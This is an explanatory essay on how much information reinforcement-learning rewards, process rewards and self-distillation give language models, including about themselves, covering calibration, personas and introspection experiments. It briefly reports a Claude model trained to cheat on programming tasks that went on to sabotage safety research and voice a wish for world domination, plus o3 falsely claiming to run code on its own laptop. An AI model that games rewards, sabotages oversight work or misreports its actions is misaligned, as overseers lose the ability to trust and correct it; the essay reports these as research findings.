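I(*g*; *S*) ≤ H(*R*₁, …, *R*_T | τ) = Σₜ H(*R*ₜ | *R*₁, …, *R*ₜ₋₁, τ) ≤ *T*

Each term in the sum is the uncertainty about one score for someone who has read the rollout and knows the earlier scores. No term can exceed 1 bit, so the total can't exceed *T* bits.

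A guessing game reaches this limit. The computer hides a string of *T* random binary digits, the model guesses every digit, and the computer marks each guess right or wrong. A wrong guess reveals the digit just as well as a right one, so the marks reveal all *T* bits. A single reward for getting the whole string right would almost always be 0 and reveal almost nothing.

Real scores carry much less information than the limit when some can be predicted from others. Suppose a checker marks 1,000 steps of a derivation, giving a 1 to every step before the first mistake and a 0 to every step from there on. The first mistake can come at any of the 1,000 steps or not at all, so there are 1,001 possible patterns, and the scores carry at most about 10 bits. As with outcome rewards, a score also carries no information if it can already be worked out from the rollout, such as a point for every line.

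The total information also can't exceed the uncertainty in whatever the scores are about. If an AIME answer has an entropy of 9.97 bits, 20,000 token scores can't provide more than 9.97 bits about it. They can provide more only about something with higher entropy, such as which steps are valid.

### New information or the same reward again

Graded rewards bring in outside information when the grades depend on separate facts. Reporting which of ten hidden tests a program passes can provide up to 10 bits, while reporting only how many it passes can provide about 3.5. But the tests usually overlap. A program that crashes on every input fails all ten, so the last nine failures add very little information.

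A value function, the name for PPO's second network, redistributes the final reward. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in the network's estimate of success. Suppose the estimate for the square-root problem starts at 0.25, rises to 0.8 when the model tests the roots, and ends at 1 when the checker accepts the answer. Testing the roots gets 0.55 of the credit and the remaining tokens share 0.2. In general, the advantages add up to

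*r* − *V*₀

where *V*₀ is the estimate at the start. This is the same total that a single advantage would give with *V*₀ as the baseline. The network learned its estimates from the rewards of earlier episodes, so it can put the credit in a better place but adds no outside information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, make the same point, that value networks keep the information bottleneck of a single score.

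A process-reward model is a network that scores the steps of a rollout, and whether it brings in outside information depends on how its training data was labelled. If mathematicians marked the steps, it passes on some of their judgement. But developers often avoid that expense by training it on final outcomes, for instance by continuing from a step several times and counting how often the answer is correct. The scores then spread the outcome rewards from those extra attempts across the steps. A process-reward model trained on a million yes-or-no labels can pass on at most a million bits beyond what it got from earlier training, even if it scores billions of steps.

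### Why DeepSeek set process rewards aside

DeepSeek tried process-reward models while developing R1 and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, a policy learns to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek found these models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

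A Stanford student project, Gernitis's *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, ran into two of these problems at once. It trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO, using an outcome reward, a process reward or a teacher's score on every token. The process reward counted each new line as a step and added up the scores of the steps still to come, so the model earned more by writing more lines. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 48%, then fell to zero as the model filled all the available space with reasoning and never gave an answer. The outcome reward raised accuracy to 52%, where it stayed. The design of this process reward was partly responsible for the collapse, since adding up the scores made the advantages about nine times their normal size. A process reward that didn't reward extra lines might have lasted longer.

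Gernitis found that a rank-1 LoRA adapter matched full training with all three signals. He had expected denser signals to need larger adapters, because there would be more bits to store, and he concludes that the information in the reward doesn't determine how large an adapter has to be. But each run had only 1,600 rollouts, and the dense scores may have carried much less than a bit per token, so perhaps none of the signals carried enough information to fill even the smallest adapter.

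Since R1, researchers have worked on both the cost of the labels and the quality of the scores. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) describes a line of work on scorers that write a critique or some reasoning before giving a score, because finding a mistake can take reasoning. *Learning to Think* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids step labels by cutting the reasoning into sections and rewarding each one for how much it improves the chance of a correct answer, with a penalty for changing the model too much. It estimates this from changes in the model's parameters. Accuracy was about 3.7% higher than with outcome-reward methods such as GRPO, and the model used its tokens twice as efficiently. The training still relies on known answers, so its outside information has the same source as an outcome reward's.

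### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation removes the need to define a step. The model being trained, called the student, writes a rollout, and a stronger model, the teacher, reads it. The software then scores each token by comparing the probabilities the two models gave it:

score = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

A token's score is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to write it, and the score serves as that token's own advantage. This brings in whatever information the teacher has and the student lacks.

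Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student solves it as an arithmetic problem and doesn't account for the ice melting. The words that begin this mistaken approach get the lowest scores. The final wrong answer gets almost no penalty, because even the teacher would be likely to give it after the same reasoning.

On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team, who started from a model that scored 55% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation did less well in the Stanford project, where it reached 43% against 52% for outcome rewards. The student there was rewarded for resembling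 the teacher rather than for being right, and it could write only 1,536 tokens, while the teacher's solutions averaged about 3,200.

The teacher also contributes less than the number of scores suggests. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* notes that the student writes text the teacher wouldn't have written, so the teacher judges it less reliably. It finds substantial noise in the scores and attributes most of the improvement to suppressing improbable tokens rather than to the teacher's guidance. A method that needs no teacher also improved reasoning substantially.

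### A model as its own teacher

In January 2026, two groups proposed using one model as both student and teacher. The teacher gets privileged information that the student can't see, such as an error message or a worked solution. The software uses the teacher only to calculate how probable the student's rollout is given that extra information.

Hübotter and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. In one example, the model correctly writes a requested function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, then receives the feedback "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the part of its code that extends the range to *n*, while the probabilities of the other tokens hardly change. The update can therefore correct the relevant tokens and leave the rest alone.

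An error message can carry far more than one bit, since it may give the line that failed and the input that caused the failure. If a task reports only success or failure, SDPO instead shows the teacher a successful rollout from the same group. The reward is then the only outside information, as it is when a model trains on its own successes. This version still averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, so some of the benefit of dense scores comes from making better use of the same reward information.

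On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO with error messages reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 41.2%. Hübotter and colleagues then averaged the token scores so that each rollout had a single advantage, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, which suggests that the feedback helped even without token-level scores. They also trained on nine very hard problems, one at a time. The starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving each in 64 attempts, so a binary reward would have carried almost no information. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, against 41.5% for repeated sampling. Nine problems is a tiny sample, but extra information should help most on problems this hard.

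The LiveCodeBench result has not held up as evidence of better programming. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out that SDPO was tested on the problems it trained on, with only some of each problem's tests held back. They repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. After 200 updates, GRPO had improved three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points on the new problems, while SDPO had made them worse by 0.5 to 9.9 points. SDPO did learn the training problems faster at first. One explanation is that an error message contains a lot of information about one program but very little about programming in general.

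The other method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), gives the teacher a reference solution. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each point in the student's own rollout. OPSD raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four sets of competition problems from 50.0% to 52.2%, while GRPO raised it to 51.3%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, OPSD matched GRPO while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens, because it used one rollout of up to 1,024 tokens per problem and GRPO used eight of up to 16,384.

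The solution seems to contribute little to those gains. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, in thinking mode, or answer more directly. Zhao and colleagues disclosed that they used the thinking format in the teacher's prompt but not in the student's. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the teacher's mode and the solution separately, then tested a Qwen3-8B student with thinking turned off. The student had started at 19.3%.

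| What the teacher saw | Accuracy with a thinking teacher | Accuracy with a non-thinking teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The student had learned to reason at length even with thinking turned off, and it did so best when the teacher had no solution. Adhinarta and colleagues also measured whether the updates pointed towards higher rewards on new problems, on a scale from −1 (the opposite direction) to 1 (the same direction). For Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored about +0.12 and OPSD about −0.16. OPSD's updates were nearly identical from one run to the next, while GRPO's varied a great deal, so self-distillation removed most of the noise but didn't move the model towards higher rewards.

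*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., July 2026) reported that privileged teachers can do harm when the student reasons at length during training. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) lowered the average maths score of all five thinking models tested. The worst affected, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. The same model improved to 39.2% with a larger teacher that saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher also saw the solution. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage. The harm appeared mainly when models could use more than 30,000 tokens. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, models trained with OPSD did as well as the original models or better.

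A teacher that is given the solution is unlikely to write "wait" or "maybe", so it gives these words low scores, even in rollouts where they lead to the right answer. After training with the larger privileged teacher, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 3.9. Kaur and colleagues think the loss of such turning points may explain the lower accuracy, but they haven't shown that it does. They note that later versions of OPSD switch off the teacher's scores on such words.

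Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that a student can never fully match a teacher with a hidden solution:

OPSD loss = loss against the average teacher + I(next token; hidden solution | problem, text so far)

For example, suppose the hidden solution to the square-root problem is equally likely to begin with the quartic or the substitution, and the teacher always follows it. Without the solution, the student can do no better than give each opening a probability of one half. The mutual information is 1 bit, and training can't remove it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 updates and then fell, and the model increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it had never been given. Their remedy uses the outcome reward to determine whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher only to determine by how much.

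The kind of information also matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, argues that privileged information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, and that the same information can harm thinking models while helping other models. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites further work in which the student learns an average of its teachers. Cursor's signal for nonexistent tools is a milder form of self-distillation in which, according to Kaur and colleagues, the teacher gets only a short hint.

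### Whether the extra bits are about the model

These experiments measured task performance, so we have to infer what the dense scores could teach a model about itself from how the software calculates them. A useful test is whether two different models would get the same scores if they wrote identical rollouts.

A fixed process-reward model gives the same step in the same proof the same score, whichever model wrote it. If step 12 divides by zero, it is wrong regardless, so the score describes the proof. A long record of such scores would still describe the model, as a record of outcome rewards does, and it would build up faster. Suppose each rollout has 50 scored steps and we want to know how reliably the model carries out 1,000 kinds of step, with 100 attempts at each. If the scores are independent and evenly spread across the kinds of step, this takes 2,000 rollouts, whereas measuring 1,000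 success rates from outcome rewards took 100,000. But as with outcome rewards, the update doesn't train the model to keep the record.

Value functions would give the two models different scores, because each value function estimates its own policy's chance of finishing the problem from that point. A value function is close to a self-model, since it is trained directly to forecast the model's success at each step. However, it belongs to a second network that the model doesn't use when it writes an answer. If a developer built the value function into the policy's own network, the shared layers might come to encode some of this information, though the model still might not be able to report it.

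A teacher's token scores would also differ between the two models, because the formula includes the student's probability. If the teacher gives "test the roots" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2, the score shows that this student tends to skip the test. Over many rollouts, the scores would record the student's habits in great detail. But the update only raises the student's probability, and the score is zero once that probability reaches 0.9. The student loses the weakness without having to represent that it had one. SDPO compares the model's own probabilities before and after feedback, which shows which of its choices the model would revise. This training also changes those choices without requiring the model to predict them.

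Dense scores can even make a model's self-knowledge worse. For example, a model that refers to a solution it has never seen is wrong about what information it has. Training that makes a model less likely to write "wait" and reconsider may also weaken its habit of checking its own work, which is the kind of self-monitoring that outcome rewards seem best able to teach.

So dense signals give a model more bits to learn from, but most of those bits still concern the task rather than the model itself. To train self-knowledge directly, a developer would have to score the model's predictions about itself.

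## How much self-knowledge is there before reinforcement learning begins?

A pretrained model's weights already determine how likely it is to give any response to any prompt. Someone with the weights and unlimited computing power could work out whether the model would follow a misleading hint, or how often it would test its roots in the square-root problem. Rewards therefore don't have to supply these facts, but the model may still be unable to use or report them.

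### What the weights determine

The argument here is analysis from definitions, not an experimental result. Write θ for the weights and *B* for some fact about how the model tends to behave, such as the probability that it answers yes to a particular question. The weights fix that probability, so no uncertainty about *B* remains for anyone who has them:

H(*B* | θ) = 0

Given the weights θ, the uncertainty about *B* is zero. A rollout τ can't reduce it further, so I(τ; *B* | θ) is also zero, and the same is true for a reward. The proof of the one-bit limit also held the weights fixed. By that accounting, a complete description of the model's tendencies needs no new bits, however many prompts it covers.

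*B* has to be a tendency, because what the model writes on one occasion also depends on random token sampling and what its tools return. A researcher who can't do the full calculation from the weights still learns about the model from a rollout, which is why people test models by running them.

The model computes with its weights but can't look anything up in them. It might need 20,000 tokens of reasoning to answer an AIME problem. The weights determine from the start which answers are likely, but a model that has to name its answer in the first token can't do all that reasoning first. It would need a much smaller computation that extracts the same fact. We can call this computation a read-out.

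### Information that a limited predictor can use

Shannon's measures ignore the cost of computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a version that includes it. They first choose a family of predictors, *V*, such as all the small networks that could run in a given time. They then define H_V(*Y* | *X*) as the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve when it predicts *Y* from *X*. Usable information is the improvement that comes from seeing *X*:

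I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

If the family contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information, but with a limited family it can be much smaller. For example, an intercepted coded message contains the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, because a reader with unlimited computation could decipher it, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Deciphering the message makes the plans usable without adding information.

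Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, the rule used in the first step of the proof of the one-bit limit. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The inequality still holds for Shannon information, so the one-bit limit stands.

In an example involving self-knowledge, a model always answers yes to half of a large set of questions and no to the other half. An observer who hasn't seen the question faces 1 bit of uncertainty about each answer. The limited predictor is a small network that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before the model starts to write. If the best such predictor is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the usable information is 0.53 bits per question. If training rearranges the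 activations so that the predictor is right 99% of the time, the usable information rises to 0.92 bits. Over 1,000 questions, the gain is nearly 400 bits of usable self-knowledge, even though the weights already determined every answer before this training.

Mao and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why a model's current score may not show how much it can learn from further training. Two checkpoints of OLMo 2 both scored 3.5% on newly generated arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. The rewards in this case did carry information about the answers, but both checkpoints received the same kind of reward, so the difference came largely from how well each could already use it.

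Game-playing programs show how much a system can learn through computation alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned games such as chess and Go from their rules, without any human games. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that Shannon's information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since its rules and training method can be described briefly. Yet the trained network was large and played better than any human. They propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Each of AlphaZero's games ended in a win, a loss or a draw, which the rules already determined from the final position. These results were useful because they guided a long computation. Outcome rewards could in principle guide a language model towards facts about itself in the same way, but AlphaZero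 learned to win because it was rewarded for winning, and rewarding a model for solving maths problems does not reward it for self-prediction.

### The part that depends on the right answers

A model's accuracy depends on both its answers and the correct answers, but its weights determine only its own answers. Suppose a programming task has hidden tests, which we can again call *S*. The weights determine which programs the model is likely to write but not which of them will pass. Given the weights, the pass rate is a function of *S*, so an episode can't carry more information about the pass rate than about *S*. An episode carries at most one bit about *S*, provided the model can't see any of the tests while it works.

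A maths problem determines its answer, but a model that can't solve the problem or check its solution still needs someone to mark its work.

This divides the self-models considered earlier into two parts. One part covers facts about the weights alone, such as that a misleading hint changes the model's answer on 30% of problems. The other covers facts that depend partly on the correct answers, such as that the hint lowers the model's accuracy by ten percentage points. The shortage of reward bits limits what a model can learn about its accuracy, but it doesn't limit how well the model could learn to predict its own answers.

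### Calibration in pretrained models

A model could estimate its accuracy from how consistently it gives the same answer, which its weights determine. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Pretraining could produce this calibration because it supplies outside information, in the form of the many correct answers in ordinary text.

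Early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. On open questions, a model could propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and it judged better after seeing many of its own attempts. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before proposing one. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. Because this training needed answers marked right or wrong, its results are weaker evidence about the self-knowledge models could already use after pretraining.

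In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base models, which have had only pretraining, much more widely. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They compared how often the most common answer came up with how often it was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with less than a billion parameters.

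Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that poor calibration leaves pretraining an easy way to reduce loss. If a model puts 70% on its top answer to certain questions but is right on only 60% of them, lowering the 70% to 60% reduces loss by about 0.03 bits per question. But to make that change, the model has to treat these questions differently from ones where it is 95% sure, starting with its first token, so it needs some internal estimate of its own confidence before it writes anything. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss further. They also assume, plausibly, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

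If they are right, pretraining encourages one narrow kind of self-prediction. This qualifies the earlier point from Asvin G. and Lindsey that training a model only to predict other people's text doesn't encourage it to represent the consequences of its own outputs.

The researchers also tested the read-out directly by training small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to immediately state which answers the model would give to school maths problems, and with what probabilities. This training needed only the model's own answers, not the correct ones. Where an adapter could learn this easily, the model also tended to be well calibrated. So some base models contain an estimate of their own answers that they stated only after a little training.

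Calibration was poor on maths problems when the base models reasoned step by step. On the school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others, so the model's consistency understated its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues expected poor calibration here, because a model that has to work out its answer usually can't predict it beforehand. This is a serious limitation here, since outcome rewards mostly train models that reason at length.

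Later training can also make calibration worse. In the same study, the base version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a version trained on demonstrations were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was much worse. DPO uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The theory does not imply that a model will be calibrated after DPO or reinforcement learning, because neither penalises misplaced confidence in the way that next-token prediction does.

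The damage may sometimes be simple to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* briefly tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but raising its sampling temperature to 2.5, which spreads its probabilities more evenly, largely fixed this on several tasks. Training had preserved the ranking of the model's answers, so adjusting this one number was enough. Choosing it from sixteen settings would take at most 4 bits of information. The paper warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no such adjustment could undo, and current runs are far more intensive than those of 2022.

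### Choosing a character

A base model can continue the words of a physicist, a child or a fictional robot, and each would give a different answer to "How good are you at chess?" The model therefore has no settled speaker whose abilities it could describe. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay published by Anthropic, that post-training (all the training after pretraining) mostly settles which of these characters, or personas, answers. They call the chosen persona the Assistant.

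On one formal account, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over characters, and post-training updates that distribution as evidence would. If training reinforces the output *y* in response to the prompt *x*, characters who would have said *y* become more probable and the rest less so. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and the conversation so far can shift the character further.

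Selecting a character can take very little information. If a million characters are equally likely, choosing one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Twenty episodes would be enough only if each one ruled out half the remaining characters. More realistically, the right character might show a certain behaviour 60% of the time and the others 50%. Each observation then provides about 0.029 bits of evidence on average, so reaching 20 bits takes about 690 observations, far fewer than the millions of episodes in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run.

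Those 20 bits could change thousands of details at once, because each character comes with its own habits, opinions and beliefs about itself. For example, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the essay, reports that training a Claude model to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The desire for world domination disappeared when the prompts asked for the cheating, so that it was no longer a sign of bad character.

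A character's self-description can be accurate because the model acts it out. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A model could gain much accurate self-knowledge this way, about its manners, its preferences and what it will refuse to do.

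This doesn't work for abilities, because a character who claims to be good at long multiplication can still get the answers wrong. An inherited self-description can also be badly wrong, since it comes from text about others. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the phrase "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

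The earlier table of success rates, with 1,000 entries at 16 levels each, shows how little selection can do here. Suppose each of the million characters filled in the table at random. Five entries have 16⁵ possible combinations, which is also about a million, so on average about one character would be right about any given five entries. That character's other 995 entries would be right only by luck. Real characters' beliefs aren't random, since a character who is good at algebra is probably good at arithmetic too. But these beliefs follow human patterns of ability, which may not fit a model that can solve competition problems and still miscount the letters in a word.

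Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can do more than select among characters learned in pretraining. For instance, no character in pretraining text could use Anthropic's format for calling tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant can. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, which suggests that post-training adds little. But in another study they cite, small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. Researchers have also found internal features that exist only in post-trained models. These made up less than 1% of the features in one study, but such features often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions, so they may have a disproportionate effect on self-reports.

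Heavy reinforcement learning might also distort the character the model started with. One reader commenting on the essay argues that large-scale training would gradually change that character, for example by altering what it counts as honest, rather than switch the model to a new one. In that case 20 bits would no longer describe the change, and the character might still describe itself as before even though its behaviour no longer matched. Marks and colleagues expect larger post-training runs to allow more behaviour that no character explains. Their impression is that the theory predicted behaviour as well in 2025 as before, even though post-training grew substantially that year, but they haven't measured this.

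### Predicting oneself and noticing changes inside

Calibration is weak evidence that a model has special access to itself, because it can come from knowing the subject well. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) provides more direct evidence by showing that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. Both the model and the others trained on records of the model's behaviour, so it should have had no consistent advantage if only the records mattered. To rule out a simple difference in ability, the researchers also trained each model in a pair to predict the other.

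This is good evidence that a model can learn to report facts about its behaviour that aren't in its training examples. But the models included GPT-4o, which had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone provides. The models also learned to do this through supervised training on their own behaviour, which teaches self-prediction much more directly than an outcome reward does.

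*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, sets a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. This is close to comparing the usable information available to two predictors with the same amount of computation. In the paper's experiments, models that reasoned about their own temperature setting seemed to introspect by a looser definition but did not meet this standard.

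Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether a model can detect a state that the researcher has planted in it. The researcher records the model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracts the average for other words, and adds the difference to the network while asking the model whether it notices an injected thought. The prompt doesn't mention bread, so the model can't get the answer by reading. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports the thought before writing the word. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The base models often reported thoughts that weren't there, and none had more successes than false alarms.

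*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeats the comparison with open models. The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers could not be used to tell whether a thought had been injected. With a moderately strong injection, the post-trained version detected 10.8% of injected thoughts and gave no false alarms. The researchers also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, and then trained the supervised version further on 5,000 preference pairs.

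| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released version after supervised training | −11.5 |
| Released version after DPO | +9.8 |
| Supervised version with DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| The same, with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| Supervised version trained only to imitate the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| Base version with DPO and no supervised stage | +8.4 |

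In OLMo, the ability to detect injected thoughts first appeared after pretraining but before the reinforcement learning stage. It also took very little preference information. Each pair shows only which of two responses is better, so 5,000 pairs carry at most 5,000 bits of preference. The responses contain far more information, but training the model to imitate the preferred ones didn't produce the ability. Leaving any single subject area out of the data didn't prevent the ability from appearing either. So few bits could hardly have specified a detector for injected thoughts, which suggests that most of what the detector needed was already in the weights.

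The evidence is less clear about what exactly was there before reinforcement learning. In Gemma, detection relies on a circuit in which some features respond to the injection and suppress others that produce a default answer of "no". The researchers didn't find this circuit in the base model, so pretraining may have produced its parts without connecting them. A base model may also have no consistent speaker to give a default answer, which would fit the persona theory. It continues a story about an experiment, and in many such stories the subject says yes.

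Even post-trained models use only part of their ability to detect injected concepts. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector, a fixed list of numbers, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts that weren't in its training, with no meaningful rise in false alarms. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models specifically to detect injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms on trials without an injection. The training appears to have redirected a process that the network already had.

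These results show that a model can learn to report an internal state with little training when that state is already present in the network. They don't show that the model will use that information. The models in *Steering Awareness* became easier to influence with injected vectors after learning to detect them. Injected concepts are also artificial internal states, and detecting them is far from knowing one's own strengths and weaknesses.

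### Abilities that later training changes

A model can't learn from pretraining how good it will become, so even an accurate belief about its abilities can become wrong during reinforcement learning. A self-description the model picked up as part of a character is especially likely to go out of date, because rewarding correct algebra doesn't directly train the model to revise what it says about its algebra.

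A read-out of the model's current confidence would change along with the network, but it could still stop matching the model's accuracy. Training on rewards makes a model more consistent, including on some problems it gets wrong. Suppose that before training, the model's most common answer to a certain type of problem appears in 50% of its attempts and is right 50% of the time. After training, it appears in 90% of attempts and is right 70% of the time. The model could in principle detect the rise to 90% from its own internal state, but it would need outside evidence about which answers are correct to learn that its accuracy is only 70%.

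How much evidence a model needs to correct its estimates of its own success rates depends on how regular its errors are. If it is overconfident by the same 20 points on every type of problem, a single correction works for all of them, and 100 independent marked problems are enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 5 points. If each of 1,000 types has its own unrelated error, the model needs 100,000 marked attempts, 100 for each type, which is as many as it would need to estimate every success rate from scratch.

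## What have models been measured to learn about themselves from reinforcement learning?

When a model trains on outcome rewards alone, its confidence usually becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. Suppose that, given what the model knows, answer A is 60% likely to be correct and answer B is 40% likely. If the model gives A in 60% of its rollouts and B in the rest, how often it gives each answer matches how likely that answer is to be correct, and its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If it always gives A, its average reward is 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the model to give its best guess every time, so it looks certain of an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

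If the model also states its confidence as a number, an outcome reward ignores that number, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out.

### Confidence before and after training

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024 during training. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence, which counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that outcome rewards alone lead a model to write the same rollout every time, but the proof doesn't establish this, because a model earns the maximum reward whether it always writes the same correct rollout or spreads its probability over several correct ones.

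Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed comparison in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asking the model to state its confidence. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. One run rewarded only the outcome, and another also scored the stated confidence.

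In the table, discrimination is the probability that the model gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by similar confidence.

| | Accuracy | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
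| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Outcome and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| **Six other datasets** | | | |
| Base model | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Outcome and confidence reward | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training with outcome rewards, the model probably stated near-total confidence in almost every answer, and its calibration on HotpotQA probably improved only because its accuracy rose. Its calibration error there fell from 0.53 to 0.37, and it got 37% of the questions wrong. With that many wrong answers, a model that always claimed to be 100% sure would have a calibration error of exactly 0.37 and a discrimination of 0.50. The other datasets fit the same pattern, with 46% of answers wrong and a calibration error of 0.46.

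The trained model still had some self-knowledge that training on outcomes hadn't taught it to report in its stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues looked at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, discrimination on HotpotQA was 0.72. They didn't report this figure for the base model, so we can't tell whether training created the signal or left it unchanged.

Other kinds of post-training can also cause overconfidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Across five pairs of models, the base versions made between 38 and 104 such errors and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. The researchers also followed one Llama model through each stage of post-training. Supervised training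 lowered the entropy of its choices, and preference training then pushed its wrong answers towards extreme confidence, all before the model received any outcome rewards.

Outcome rewards also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn 0, guessing can raise the model's reward but never lower it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusals often drop sharply after this kind of training, and that more strongly trained models attempt far more questions.

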